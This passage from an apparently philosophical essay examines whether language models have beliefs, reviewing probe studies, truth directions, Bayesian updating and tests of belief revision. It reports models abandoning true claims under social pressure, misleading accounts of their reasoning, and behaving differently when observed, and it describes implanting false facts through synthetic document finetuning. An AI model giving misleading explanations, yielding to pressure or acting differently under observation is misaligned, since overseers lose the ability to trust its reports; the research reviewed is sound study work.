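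In work published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", without describing the board or the rules. The model, Othello-GPT, learned to give legal moves a high probability, even in games it had not seen. To find out whether it kept track of the board, the researchers used probes, in roughly these steps:

1. Run the model on many games and save its activations, a list of numbers h, after each move.
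2. Work out the real board at each point and label every square black, white or blank.
3. For each square, train a separate classifier that receives only h and has to give the correct label. The simplest classifier, a linear probe, computes a score w · h + b for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the numbers w and b.
4. Test the classifiers on positions that they did not see in training.

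Li and colleagues used non-linear probes, which got only 1.7 percent of squares wrong. The activations therefore carried information about the board, but so does the list of moves, since anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the board from it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful enough probe could recover the moves from the activations and then compute the board from them. In that case, Othello-GPT might not represent the board even though the probe would.

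To rule this out, the researchers altered the activations so that the probe detected, for instance, a white disc in place of a black one, and then let the model finish its computation. The model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, although its input was still the list of moves that had produced the original board. This also worked for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce. The model's predictions followed the altered state even though that state misrepresented the game, much as the nursing robot goes to the empty drawer.

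Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe could read the board well if they labelled discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Their result shows how much a probe's success depends on the researcher's choice of concepts. Other researchers have suggested that Othello-GPT works out its next move from the board using thousands of special-purpose rules rather than a few general ones. If so, it still represents the board, but its use of that representation looks less like reasoning.

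### Reasoning, structure and selection

From the main philosophical theories of representation, Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions, and they argue that language models meet all of them:

- Information: the state carries information about the world.
- Causal efficacy: the state affects what the system does.
- Folk-psychological reasoning: its effects resemble ordinary reasoning from a belief or desire.
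- Structural match: relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent.
- Selection: the states arose through a process, such as evolution, that favoured them for what they do.

The Othello experiment is evidence that a model can meet the conditions on information and causal efficacy. The condition on reasoning comes from Fodor and is harder to meet. If a state that marked the pills as being in the cupboard made a model write limericks, the state would have an effect, but not one that makes sense given its content.

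Some of the evidence for this condition comes from work by Adam Shai and colleagues (2024). They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on symbols from an artificial process. The process moves at random between hidden states, and each step produces a visible symbol. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, an observer has to keep track of the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, b(s) = P(s | x₁, …, xₜ). When another symbol x arrives, the observer updates these probabilities by

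b′(s′) ∝ Σₛ b(s) · P(s′, x | s),

where P(s′, x | s) is the chance that the process moves from s to s′ and produces x. Shai and colleagues found that the networks' activations encoded these probabilities, in the geometric arrangement that the theory predicts. Goldstein and Levinstein regard the encoded probabilities as the network's credences about the hidden state.

The experiment shows that training on prediction can lead a network to represent the causes of what it observes, but not how often this happens in large models trained on ordinary text. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), who tested models on games, logic puzzles and navigation, found that a system could perform well on existing tests without having a very coherent internal model of the domain.

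Structural theories treat a representation as something like a map, on which the distances between symbols match the distances between places. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2 models, which had learned from text alone, and used them to predict the locations of cities and landmarks and the dates of events. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few grids of numbers with labels such as "north" or "east". GPT-3 could then label grids that called for "south" or "west", even when the researchers rotated all the directions. Patel and Pavlick tested only GPT-3's answers, so their result is weaker evidence about its internal states. Structure also doesn't settle what a state represents, because different sets of things can have the same structure, just as a map with no names on it could fit more than one island.

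Selection might narrow down what a state represents. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of responding to, and it gets this function from its history. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and evolution preserved those states because they helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training does something similar, since it keeps the weights that reduce a model's errors. They see no reason why it should matter to the theory that adjustments to weights, unlike mutations, aren't random.

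A more serious difficulty is that the same history can support several descriptions of a state's function. Some philosophers think that the toad represents flies, and others that it represents only small, dark, moving things. Similarly, someone could describe a state in a language model as tracking where the pills are or as tracking what texts tend to say about the pills. Training rewards correct predictions of text, so it favours the first description only to the extent that the model predicts text by tracking where the pills are.

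Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the five conditions to some degree, and that there may be no fact about how much is enough. They think language models meet the conditions to a much higher degree. They also think belief requires dispositions to act as well as representations, and consider the evidence on those dispositions inconclusive.

### From representing to believing

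A language model can write a detective story in which the butler is the murderer, or explain why someone thinks the Earth is flat. It may represent all of this without taking any of it to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that tags a claim as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and whose tags help determine what the model writes.

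They look inside the model partly because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs do not carry over. Economists can pay people by the Brier score, which gives someone who announces a probability x for a claim 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person with a credence of c then expects to earn

c[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − c)(1 − x²),

which is greatest when x = c. With a credence of 0.75, she expects about 81 cents if she announces 0.75 and only 75 cents if she announces 1, so it pays to be honest. A language model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can inspect and change every activation in a model, which nobody can do with a brain.

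Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the tags to be mostly correct on subjects where the model should have true beliefs, such as capital cities. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. This standard is too weak by itself, because other properties coincide with truth in any collection of settled facts. A probe that seems to detect truth might be detecting whether most Westerners believe a claim, or whether the claim is easy to verify online.

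*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, by Levinstein and Herrmann, had already reported a failure of this kind. Language models often state falsehoods with great conviction, and one way to catch this would be to read their beliefs from their activations. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) had trained probes to do so and reported high accuracy, but their data contained no negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

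In some layers, a probe can do much worse than guessing. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports results as an AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on simple affirmative sentences were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences, their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, so they almost always ranked the false sentence above the true one. The problem went away in the middle layers.

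A finding by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests an explanation. They concluded that language models track truth along two directions in the space of activations. One, t_G, works for all sentences, and the other, t_P, reverses when a sentence is negated. In simplified form, the activations for a sentence are

h = m + τt_G + τπt_P,

where m is an average, τ is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and π is +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. A probe that has seen only affirmative sentences will learn the combined direction t_G + t_P. On a negated sentence, the part of its score that depends on truth is τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²). If t_P is the longer of the two, true sentences get lower scores than false ones. If they are equally long, the probe can only guess. In the early layers, the probe may be detecting that Paris goes with "capital of France" while missing what the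 sentence claims about them. That would be a useful thing for a model to represent, but it is not a belief that the sentence is true.

Coherence requires the tags to fit together. A model that tags "Paris is in France" as true should tag its negation as false, and it should give the same tag to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's credences in the two should add up to 1. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) trained probes mainly on a requirement like this, and those probes also failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated sentences. The requirement is easy to satisfy by tracking something other than truth, since what is true in some imaginary world is as coherent as what is true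 in ours.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work on different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Researchers could then train a probe on settled facts and apply it to questions they cannot answer. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, because it concerns how useful the state is to researchers. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, so a lack of uniformity is weaker evidence against belief than incoherence is.

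Use requires the model to rely on the tags to produce its text. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends the newspaper, it was using that state. Use is harder to test for truth than for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on the system's goals. Changing what a model believes about umbrellas would affect its writing in one way if it were honest and in another if it were deceptive.

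*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) provides evidence that language models use their representations of whether an answer is correct, in a case where it is fairly clear what to expect. It examines when models retract wrong answers they have just given. Probes indicated that models tended to represent the answers they kept as correct and those they retracted as incorrect, even where this did not match the facts. Steering a model's activations towards "correct" made it retract less, and steering them towards "incorrect" made it retract much more. The same state could therefore be wrong and still guide the model's behaviour, as a representation should.

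Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four standards. They trained controlled linear probes on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and on single attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. They then steered activations along the directions the probes had found. In large models, the probes were strongly sensitive to truth, and steering reliably changed the models' later behaviour. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that were consistent across domains, but coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the findings support attributing attitudes such as belief to language models on accounts like minimal functionalism.

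This is much better evidence than the early probes provided, since it shows both accuracy and use in one study. How strongly it supports belief depends on what "moderate" coherence means. People's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, and Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for enough coherence to make the concept of belief useful. But the early probes failed precisely when they had to give a sentence and its negation opposite tags, so a representationalist has reason to examine coherence most closely.

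### Whether to look inside or watch what the system does

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can establish that a model has beliefs. Their main objection is that even a state that met all four standards might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls an acceptance, rather than a belief. To accept a proposition is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the case, even if she privately doubts it. An acceptance can guide behaviour, cover many subjects and fit with other acceptances, and it may often be true. But it depends on what is at stake, whereas a belief stays the same across contexts and responds to evidence. To tell the two apart, an observer has to change the stakes or the evidence and see how the state responds, and Friedman and Duede think current probes are too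 coarse for this. They raise a similar problem about people with fragmented beliefs, who draw on different beliefs in different situations.

They compare the study of language models with neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues (2017) argued that researchers should begin with behaviour. Nobody would discover flight, for example, by studying an ostrich feather. Weakly electric fish, a less obvious example, use an electric field to locate things in the dark. Researchers first applied electrical signals to the whole fish and mapped its response. After watching how the fish catch prey, they realised that such broad signals mostly come from other fish and that prey produce narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

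For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompt, the available tools and the length and content of the conversation, then observing what the system does. They cite Jiayi Geng and colleagues (2025), who found that models' stated opinions shifted after debates or further reading, and so did their choices when they could act on those opinions. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, also work from behaviour. They had models choose between pairs of options that differed in graded attributes, examined whether the choices followed a systematic pattern, and compared that pattern with the attribute the model said had mattered most.

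Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for looking inside a model remain strong where its behaviour is likely to mislead. In their example, a company uses a language model to interview job candidates and recommend whom to hire. The model might rely on a candidate's race but give an unrelated, respectable reason. The company could not detect this from the stated reason alone, but it might by comparing many recommendations. Friedman and Duede themselves note that models' accounts of their own reasoning are often misleading, and that a system might behave differently if it detects that someone is observing it. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein described models' behaviour as very limited. Developers have since given models tools to search, write code and send email. Researchers now have more behaviour to study, but a misleading explanation could also conceal more.

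The objection about acceptance is stronger against using a probe in a single setting than against using one at all. Researchers could read a model's tag for "the pills are in the drawer" while varying how serious a mistake would be and keeping the evidence the same. If the tag changed with the stakes, it would look like acceptance rather than belief. Friedman and Duede say that designing data for such a test would be a research task in itself, but they do not call it impossible, and they expect interpretability research to produce some important results. Their recommendation suits a dispositionalist best, since on that view the difference between believing and accepting is just a difference in behaviour across contexts. A representationalist would treat the same behaviour as evidence about which state the model is in.

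### Whether a model's states mean anything

A state might pass every test of how a system uses it and still not be about anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues for a conclusion close to this. Its premises are that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

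To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that this is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners understood something else. They extend the point to all words, because any sounds or marks could have belonged to countless different languages.

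Someone could accept this premise and still hold that a model has beliefs that its words fail to express. The second premise is more threatening, but a critic of machine belief cannot assume it, because the critic is trying to establish that the system has no attitudes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend it by describing how models process text. Tokens often do not correspond to words or other units of meaning. The token "bat" receives the same numbers whether it stands for the animal or the sports equipment. A transformer could also process amino acids or the brain activity of a fish, and nothing in its numbers would indicate which it was processing. Finally, training rewards only predicting tokens, so if a model has any implicit beliefs, they concern statistical correlations between tokens.

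The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step. Each layer then revises a token's numbers using the tokens before it, so "bat" ends up with different activations after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket. The model can therefore distinguish the two uses, though this does not prove that one of these states is about animals. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the point about training that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. The networks in Shai's experiment received only symbols but still came to represent the process that generated them.

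A related objection is the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad described in 1990. The problem is how symbols could have meaning for a system itself, and not only for the people who interpret them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) illustrated it with a highly intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. The octopus learns to imitate the islanders' messages without seeing what they write about. Bender and Koller argue that when an islander invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus cannot know what the message is about. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they think it could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They add that cats are causally connected to a model through the text people write about cats. The objection does not apply in the same way to models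 that process images.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) challenge the first premise. In an example adapted from theirs, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but she has still said something false about Peano. She can refer to him because she picked up his name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models pick up names in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that a person borrows a name's reference only if she intends to use the name as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen respond that any such intention must require very little, since most speakers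 could not describe it, and that they know of no clear argument that a language model cannot have one.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not require speakers to think explicitly about meaning either. On their account, a speaker has implicit beliefs about what words mean if she has a system of concepts that correspond to the words and model their meanings. She has an implicit intention to communicate a thought if that thought explains what she says. These are claims about internal organisation, so researchers can look for something similar in a language model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the same internal features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and that circuits specific to each language handled only the final step of translation. A feature that is shared by three languages and leads to a suitable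 word in each is hard to explain as a record of how often particular tokens occur together. It resembles the kind of concept that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe, although it could still be unclear what the concept refers to. That would be less of a problem for a robot that can look in the drawer, because it could use its camera to check whether the pills were there.

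## Does the system have to draw inferences from it?

A state can represent something and guide behaviour without being a belief. Fluent speakers of English notice at once when a sentence is ungrammatical, and many linguists explain this by supposing that speakers' minds store rules of grammar that most speakers have never heard of. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that people do not believe these rules. He called the stored rules subdoxastic states, meaning that they are below the level of belief.

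Stich gave two reasons. People can usually report what they believe, but they cannot report these rules. They also almost never combine the rules with their beliefs to draw conclusions. Suppose a linguistics student believes that if a certain rule holds, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Even if her language system stores that rule, this will not lead her to conclude that he is mistaken. But if she comes to believe the rule after reading a paper about it, she will probably draw that conclusion at once.

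A thin account can adopt the second reason without mentioning consciousness. Suppose that only the pill-fetching robot's steering routine could read the record of where the pills are. That record would be a subdoxastic state. The robot would drive to the right drawer, but it could not infer that the drawer is not empty, or that anyone who wheels the cabinet away will take the pills too. The state that marks "People" as plural in a language model may be similar. It helps the model choose "are" over "is", but this does not show that the model can use it for anything else.

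### Consequences, contradictions and evidence

Inferential integration involves drawing consequences from a belief, rejecting what contradicts it and revising it when the evidence changes. If the robot believes the pills are in the drawer and learns that the drawer is locked, it should conclude that it needs the key. It should not also believe the pills are in the cupboard. If it opens the drawer and finds nothing, it should stop believing they are there.

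A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A hospital database may reject a second birth date for the same patient but never calculate her age. A conspiracy theorist may draw many conclusions from his theory and explain away all the evidence against it. Logic also doesn't determine which ability to use, as Gilbert Harman pointed out in *Change in View* (1986). Someone who believes p and "if p then q" can come to believe q, but if q is absurd, she may do better to give up p.

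Suppose a language model advises a nurse. It affirms that Mr Hale is allergic to penicillin (p), and that if he is, he should not take amoxicillin (if p then q). The nurse asks in 100 different wordings whether Mr Hale should take amoxicillin. The model says no to 90 of them, but yes to the ten that mention that he has a chest infection.

Uncertainty can excuse some failures of this kind. If "if p then q" means "either not p, or q", probability theory requires that

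P(q) ≥ P(p) + P(if p then q) − 1.

A model with a credence of 0.7 in each premise can coherently have a credence as low as 0.4 in q, so it can affirm both premises and doubt the conclusion. If its credence in each premise is 0.95, its credence in q must be at least 0.9 to be coherent, so the ten wrong answers need another explanation.

Further questions can help explain the error. If the model corrects itself as soon as the nurse mentions the allergy, it had the information and failed to apply it, as a tired doctor might. If it goes wrong only when a question mentions an infection, it has the belief in most contexts but not in that one. But if it also cannot say whether Mr Hale may take ampicillin (another penicillin) or whether his chart needs an allergy warning, it draws hardly any inferences from p, so it has stored a sentence about the allergy without believing it.

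*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) includes an early test of this form. Among only the cases where a model accepted both A and "A implies B", it checked whether the model also accepted B. Larger Claude models tended to be somewhat more accurate and coherent, but Claude 1.2 was an exception and did best of all the models tested. The paper warns that consistency in answering questions might not carry over to other contexts.

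### How much integration is enough?

People fail such tests too. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis recalled that he used to hold three beliefs that could not all be true: that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He suggested that his beliefs had been divided into separate fragments, each consistent, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. On this view, which philosophers call fragmentation, Lewis did believe that the railway ran roughly north to south, although he failed to combine that belief with his belief about the street.

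Even a perfectly consistent person cannot draw every consequence of what she believes. The rules of chess settle whether White can force a win, but a player can know the rules without knowing whether White can. Christopher Cherniak therefore proposed in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that a believer must make some of the sound inferences that seem appropriate given her aims, but need not make all of them. Schwitzgebel also notes that human believers are far from consistent, and concludes that the bar for belief* should not be too high.

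However, fragmentation could make beliefs far too easy to attribute. An interpreter who can add a new fragment for every inconsistency could treat any list of memorised answers as the beliefs of an extremely fragmented mind. To prevent this, the fragments have to be few enough, and their boundaries regular enough, that an observer can predict which one will guide the system next. Dennett's test for real patterns offers a way to state this requirement, because it compares the length of a description with the length of the data it describes. "It believes that Mr Hale should not take amoxicillin, except when someone mentions an infection" is much shorter than a list of 100 answers. If the exceptions had no pattern and were nearly as common as the correct answers, the description would have to be almost as long as the list.

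### Whether models draw consequences

If a model believes a fact, it should do well on questions related to that fact. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model that gives the same correct answer every time also does well on related questions. They began with 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as a report that six other AI agents had given the same wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 33.8 percent.

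To find out which facts held up better, they wrote questions about closely related facts and calculated a score,

S = f₀ × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ)^(1/m),

where f₀ is how often the model answers the original question correctly and f₁ to fₘ are how often it answers the m related ones correctly. A model that always gets the original right, but gets two related questions right 90 and 40 percent of the time, scores 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In a milder test with a single piece of social pressure, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 100 to 82.4 percent on the 35 percent of facts with the highest scores, and from 99.4 to 70.8 percent on the 35 percent with the lowest. The other three models showed a similar difference.

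Facts that fit into a network were therefore harder to change. But a high score does not prove that the model infers anything, since it could have memorised each related fact separately. A false fact is a better test, because the model cannot have learned its consequences from ordinary text.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in the model Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Their most successful method was synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the false fact as true, and the researchers trained Llama further on 40,000 of them, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. They compared this method with stating the fact persuasively in the prompt and with mechanistic editing, which changes the particular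 weights associated with a fact.

The researchers then gave the model tasks where the false fact was relevant. For the cake example, it had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Models that had learned the fact from documents or received it in the prompt usually applied it, except when it was blatantly false. One model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, instead of an inverse square law, even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Mechanistic editing rarely had such wide effects.

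The model may be recalling some of these conclusions, because the researchers based the documents on descriptions that included possible implications of each fact. Recall is less likely to explain conclusions several steps from the fact, such as the one about planets. The results are good evidence that training can give a model a false representation that it uses in reasoning about other subjects. A speaker cannot use Stich's stored rules of grammar in this way.

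This ability varies by task. Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models in *BayesBench*, ranging from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In one task, the models had to infer a hidden quantity from evidence that arrived over several turns. In others, they had to use what they had inferred to predict an outcome. Larger models were better at inferring the hidden quantity, but they did not reliably use it to make better predictions.

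People also draw consequences from claims they do not believe. A novelist whose hero is allergic to penicillin will work out what his doctor would say. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses follow-up questions to separate believing a false claim from merely stating it. After the model makes the claim, a user asks a question whose answer should depend on whether the model believes it, and a judge decides whether the reply fits the claim. A reply that contradicts the claim is good evidence that the model did not believe it, but a reply that fits is weaker evidence of belief, because a model that stays in character would give the same one.

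### Whether models exclude contradictions

In Schwitzgebel's manganese example from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave iron two different atomic numbers in a single answer. The model had enough information to infer that one of them was wrong. Schwitzgebel contrasts such cases with widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. He finds that models are very stable on these facts and make good use of inferential connections.

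The model that learned the inverse cube law from documents contradicted itself more systematically. It used the law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. This resembles Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railway, since the kind of task predicts which view the model will express. Saying that the model believes the law, or that it doesn't, describes it well only if we also say in which contexts.

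Measuring consistency is difficult because a model that knows more tends to give more correct answers, and correct answers are consistent with each other. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by writing multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. This let them test whether a model's beliefs changed as the text it was working on grew longer, without also testing whether it could find the right answer. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but those models also made more logical errors. Keeping a view and reasoning correctly from it are evidently different skills, so a good result on one does not establish the other.

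### Whether models revise on evidence

The standard rule for revising credences is Bayes' theorem. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.75 that the pills are in the drawer and 0.25 that they are in the cupboard. A nurse then says that she saw them in the cupboard. The robot assumes that she would say this 90 percent of the time if they were there and 10 percent of the time if they were in the drawer. Its new credence that they are in the drawer should be

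(0.75 × 0.1) / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.25.

Studies of whether language models follow this rule disagree, partly because they set different tasks. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues gave models sequences of flips of a biased coin. The models broadly followed Bayes' theorem, and departed from it mainly because of a poor starting estimate, not a failure to update. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) found that larger and more capable models updated more coherently. However, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally violated the theorem across a range of scenarios.

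Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, help explain why there is no single answer. They compared several ways a model can take in evidence and measured how far each departed from a Bayesian update, which they call the information processing gap. Some came close to Bayes' theorem, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often produced better task results than exact Bayesian calculation, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong.

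Suppose the nurse often confuses the two places and is right only 60 percent of the time. The correct credence that the pills are in the drawer would then be about 0.67. A robot that applied Bayes' theorem to its mistaken assumptions would still arrive at 0.25, while one that always moved cautiously, say to 0.6, would be much closer. So an exact update is not always a sign of good judgement, and a departure from Bayes' theorem does not show that a system ignores evidence.

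Changing one's mind without new evidence is a clearer failure. In *From Drift to Coherence*, a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Its own answers give it no new evidence about the subject, so its credences should not change on average. They drift at first, like those of a person who becomes surer of something by repeating it, but settle into a coherent pattern after enough answers.

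### Whether beliefs survive a challenge

Good revision also requires keeping a belief when someone challenges it without good reason. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Models that had learned the false fact from documents mostly kept to it, and defended it through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions, though they held less firmly to the most implausible facts. Models that had only read the fact in a prompt often abandoned it. Longer reasoning made little difference when the researchers used documents to implant six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length.

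Probes would have missed much of this contrast. A standard truth probe usually classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false, whether the model had learned the false fact from documents or been given it in a prompt. If that classification were enough for belief, the two kinds of model would have been about equally good candidates. Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe, on a smaller model, to separate true facts from false ones, including implanted ones. It identified most of the implanted facts as false but missed the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. They note that a probe could succeed by detecting some quirk of the documents, so its success does not prove that the model disbelieves the facts.

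*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a later attempt to make prompts more effective by training a model on synthetic documents with the relevant fact stated in the prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the resulting beliefs still did not withstand repeated objections in conversation. It may be reasonable for a model to give up the belief. If its only evidence is an unsupported statement in the prompt, and everything else it has learned points the other way, someone who objects is probably right.

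The same excuse does not apply to 2 + 2 = 4. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tests whether language models have beliefs that many other beliefs depend on and that people normally protect from challenge. It takes a deflationary approach, counting a model as committed to a proposition if the model endorses it, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. The test uses five false statements: that the Earth is flat, the Apollo landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, and 2 + 2 = 5.

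In each conversation, the model first rejected the false statement. The researchers then pressured it in four ways. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model trained on text cannot really know anything, exploited small concessions it had made, and criticised the way it argued. They offered no evidence about the Earth, Spain or arithmetic. A model "capitulated" if it endorsed the false statement or suspended judgement about the true one, but not if it merely said that it was not certain.

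All eight models from October 2025 gave in to appeals to friendship and trust, typically after three to eight turns. Some of the eight newer models tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals. They gave in later, when they accepted that they could not independently validate their own reasoning and treated this as a reason to withdraw the specific claim. None of the models kept the belief while admitting that it could not answer the argument.

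The design supports only a narrow conclusion. Sokol and colleagues ran five conversations for each model and statement, and counted a model as giving way if it capitulated in any one of them, so the results do not show how often models give way. They did not run the same conversations with people. The paper also says in one place that a conversation ended at the first capitulation and in another that it continued for all 20 turns. An earlier abstract of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* concluded that all current models fall short of human-level cognition. The revised version claims only that the five beliefs were not reliably protected under these conditions.

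A belief need not be a core belief. A person who believes that her friend lives in Germany will give up that belief as soon as someone credible tells her that he has moved. A model might also have been humouring the user, although the researchers excluded answers that it explicitly presented as hypothetical. After accepting that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described how ships and sunsets would look on a flat Earth. Someone who believed the Earth was flat might do that, but so might someone writing a story.

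The results still count against the claim that these models believe such things in every context, because the models changed what they said without receiving relevant evidence. A fuller test would also give them real evidence against some of their beliefs. A system that never revised its beliefs would pass Sokol and colleagues' test perfectly, but it would be worse at belief revision than one that sometimes changes its answers without relevant evidence.

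### Rationality and the norms of belief

Some philosophers think that such failures show that language models have no beliefs at all. In *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* (2024), Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue from rationality. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, in the sense that it responds correctly to its evidence.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational in that sense.
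3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

A defender of a thin account can ask how rational premise 1 requires a thinker to be. If it requires nearly always responding correctly, it excludes people. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told participants that 85 percent of a city's taxis were green and 15 percent blue, and that a witness who identified colours correctly 80 percent of the time had said the taxi in an accident was blue. The probability that the taxi was blue is only about 41 percent, because there are so many green taxis to mistake for blue ones. The most common answer was 80 percent, but nobody concludes from this mistake that the participants had no beliefs about taxis.

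If premise 1 requires only some ability to respond to evidence, it is much more plausible, but premise 2 becomes doubtful, because the models that were shown coin flips responded to evidence quite well. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that such models respond to patterns in text, not to evidence about coins, so their success is not the right kind of rationality. This answer would return the argument from how often models make mistakes to what their states represent. Stoljar and Zhang would also have to explain why a model that represents the coin's bias and adjusts its prediction after each flip is not responding to evidence about the coin.

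Camila Hernandez Flowerman bases an argument on the idea, which many philosophers accept, that belief is subject to a norm, for example that one ought to believe something only if it is true. She distinguishes philosophers who deny that belief has any norm from mere constitutivists and normativists. Mere constitutivists allow that there might be a norm, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, perhaps as moving bishops diagonally is part of what we mean by chess. Normativists think the norm makes a more substantial demand on believers. She argues that if either the mere constitutivists or the normativists are right, language models cannot have beliefs, given their structure.

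Her conclusion does not rule out the first position, and most thin accounts do not mention norms. A defender of a thin account can also accept a modest norm and explain it by function. A heart that does not pump blood is failing to do what it should, although it knows nothing about blood. In the same sense, the robot's record of the pills should match where the pills are, and it is defective when someone has moved them, whether or not the robot understands the norm.

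A normativist will probably reply that this is the wrong kind of "ought". We can ask a person why she believes something and criticise her if she has no good reason, but it makes no sense to criticise a heart. On this view, a believer must be able to recognise a reason as a reason. But dogs and infants cannot do this either, and most people would say that a dog scratching at a cupboard believes there is food inside. A philosopher who follows Davidson in tying belief to language may deny that the dog has beliefs. Anyone who accepts that it does needs a norm that applies to dogs but not to language models, which can at least state their reasons and withdraw a claim when someone shows them it is wrong.

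## Does the system have to act on it?

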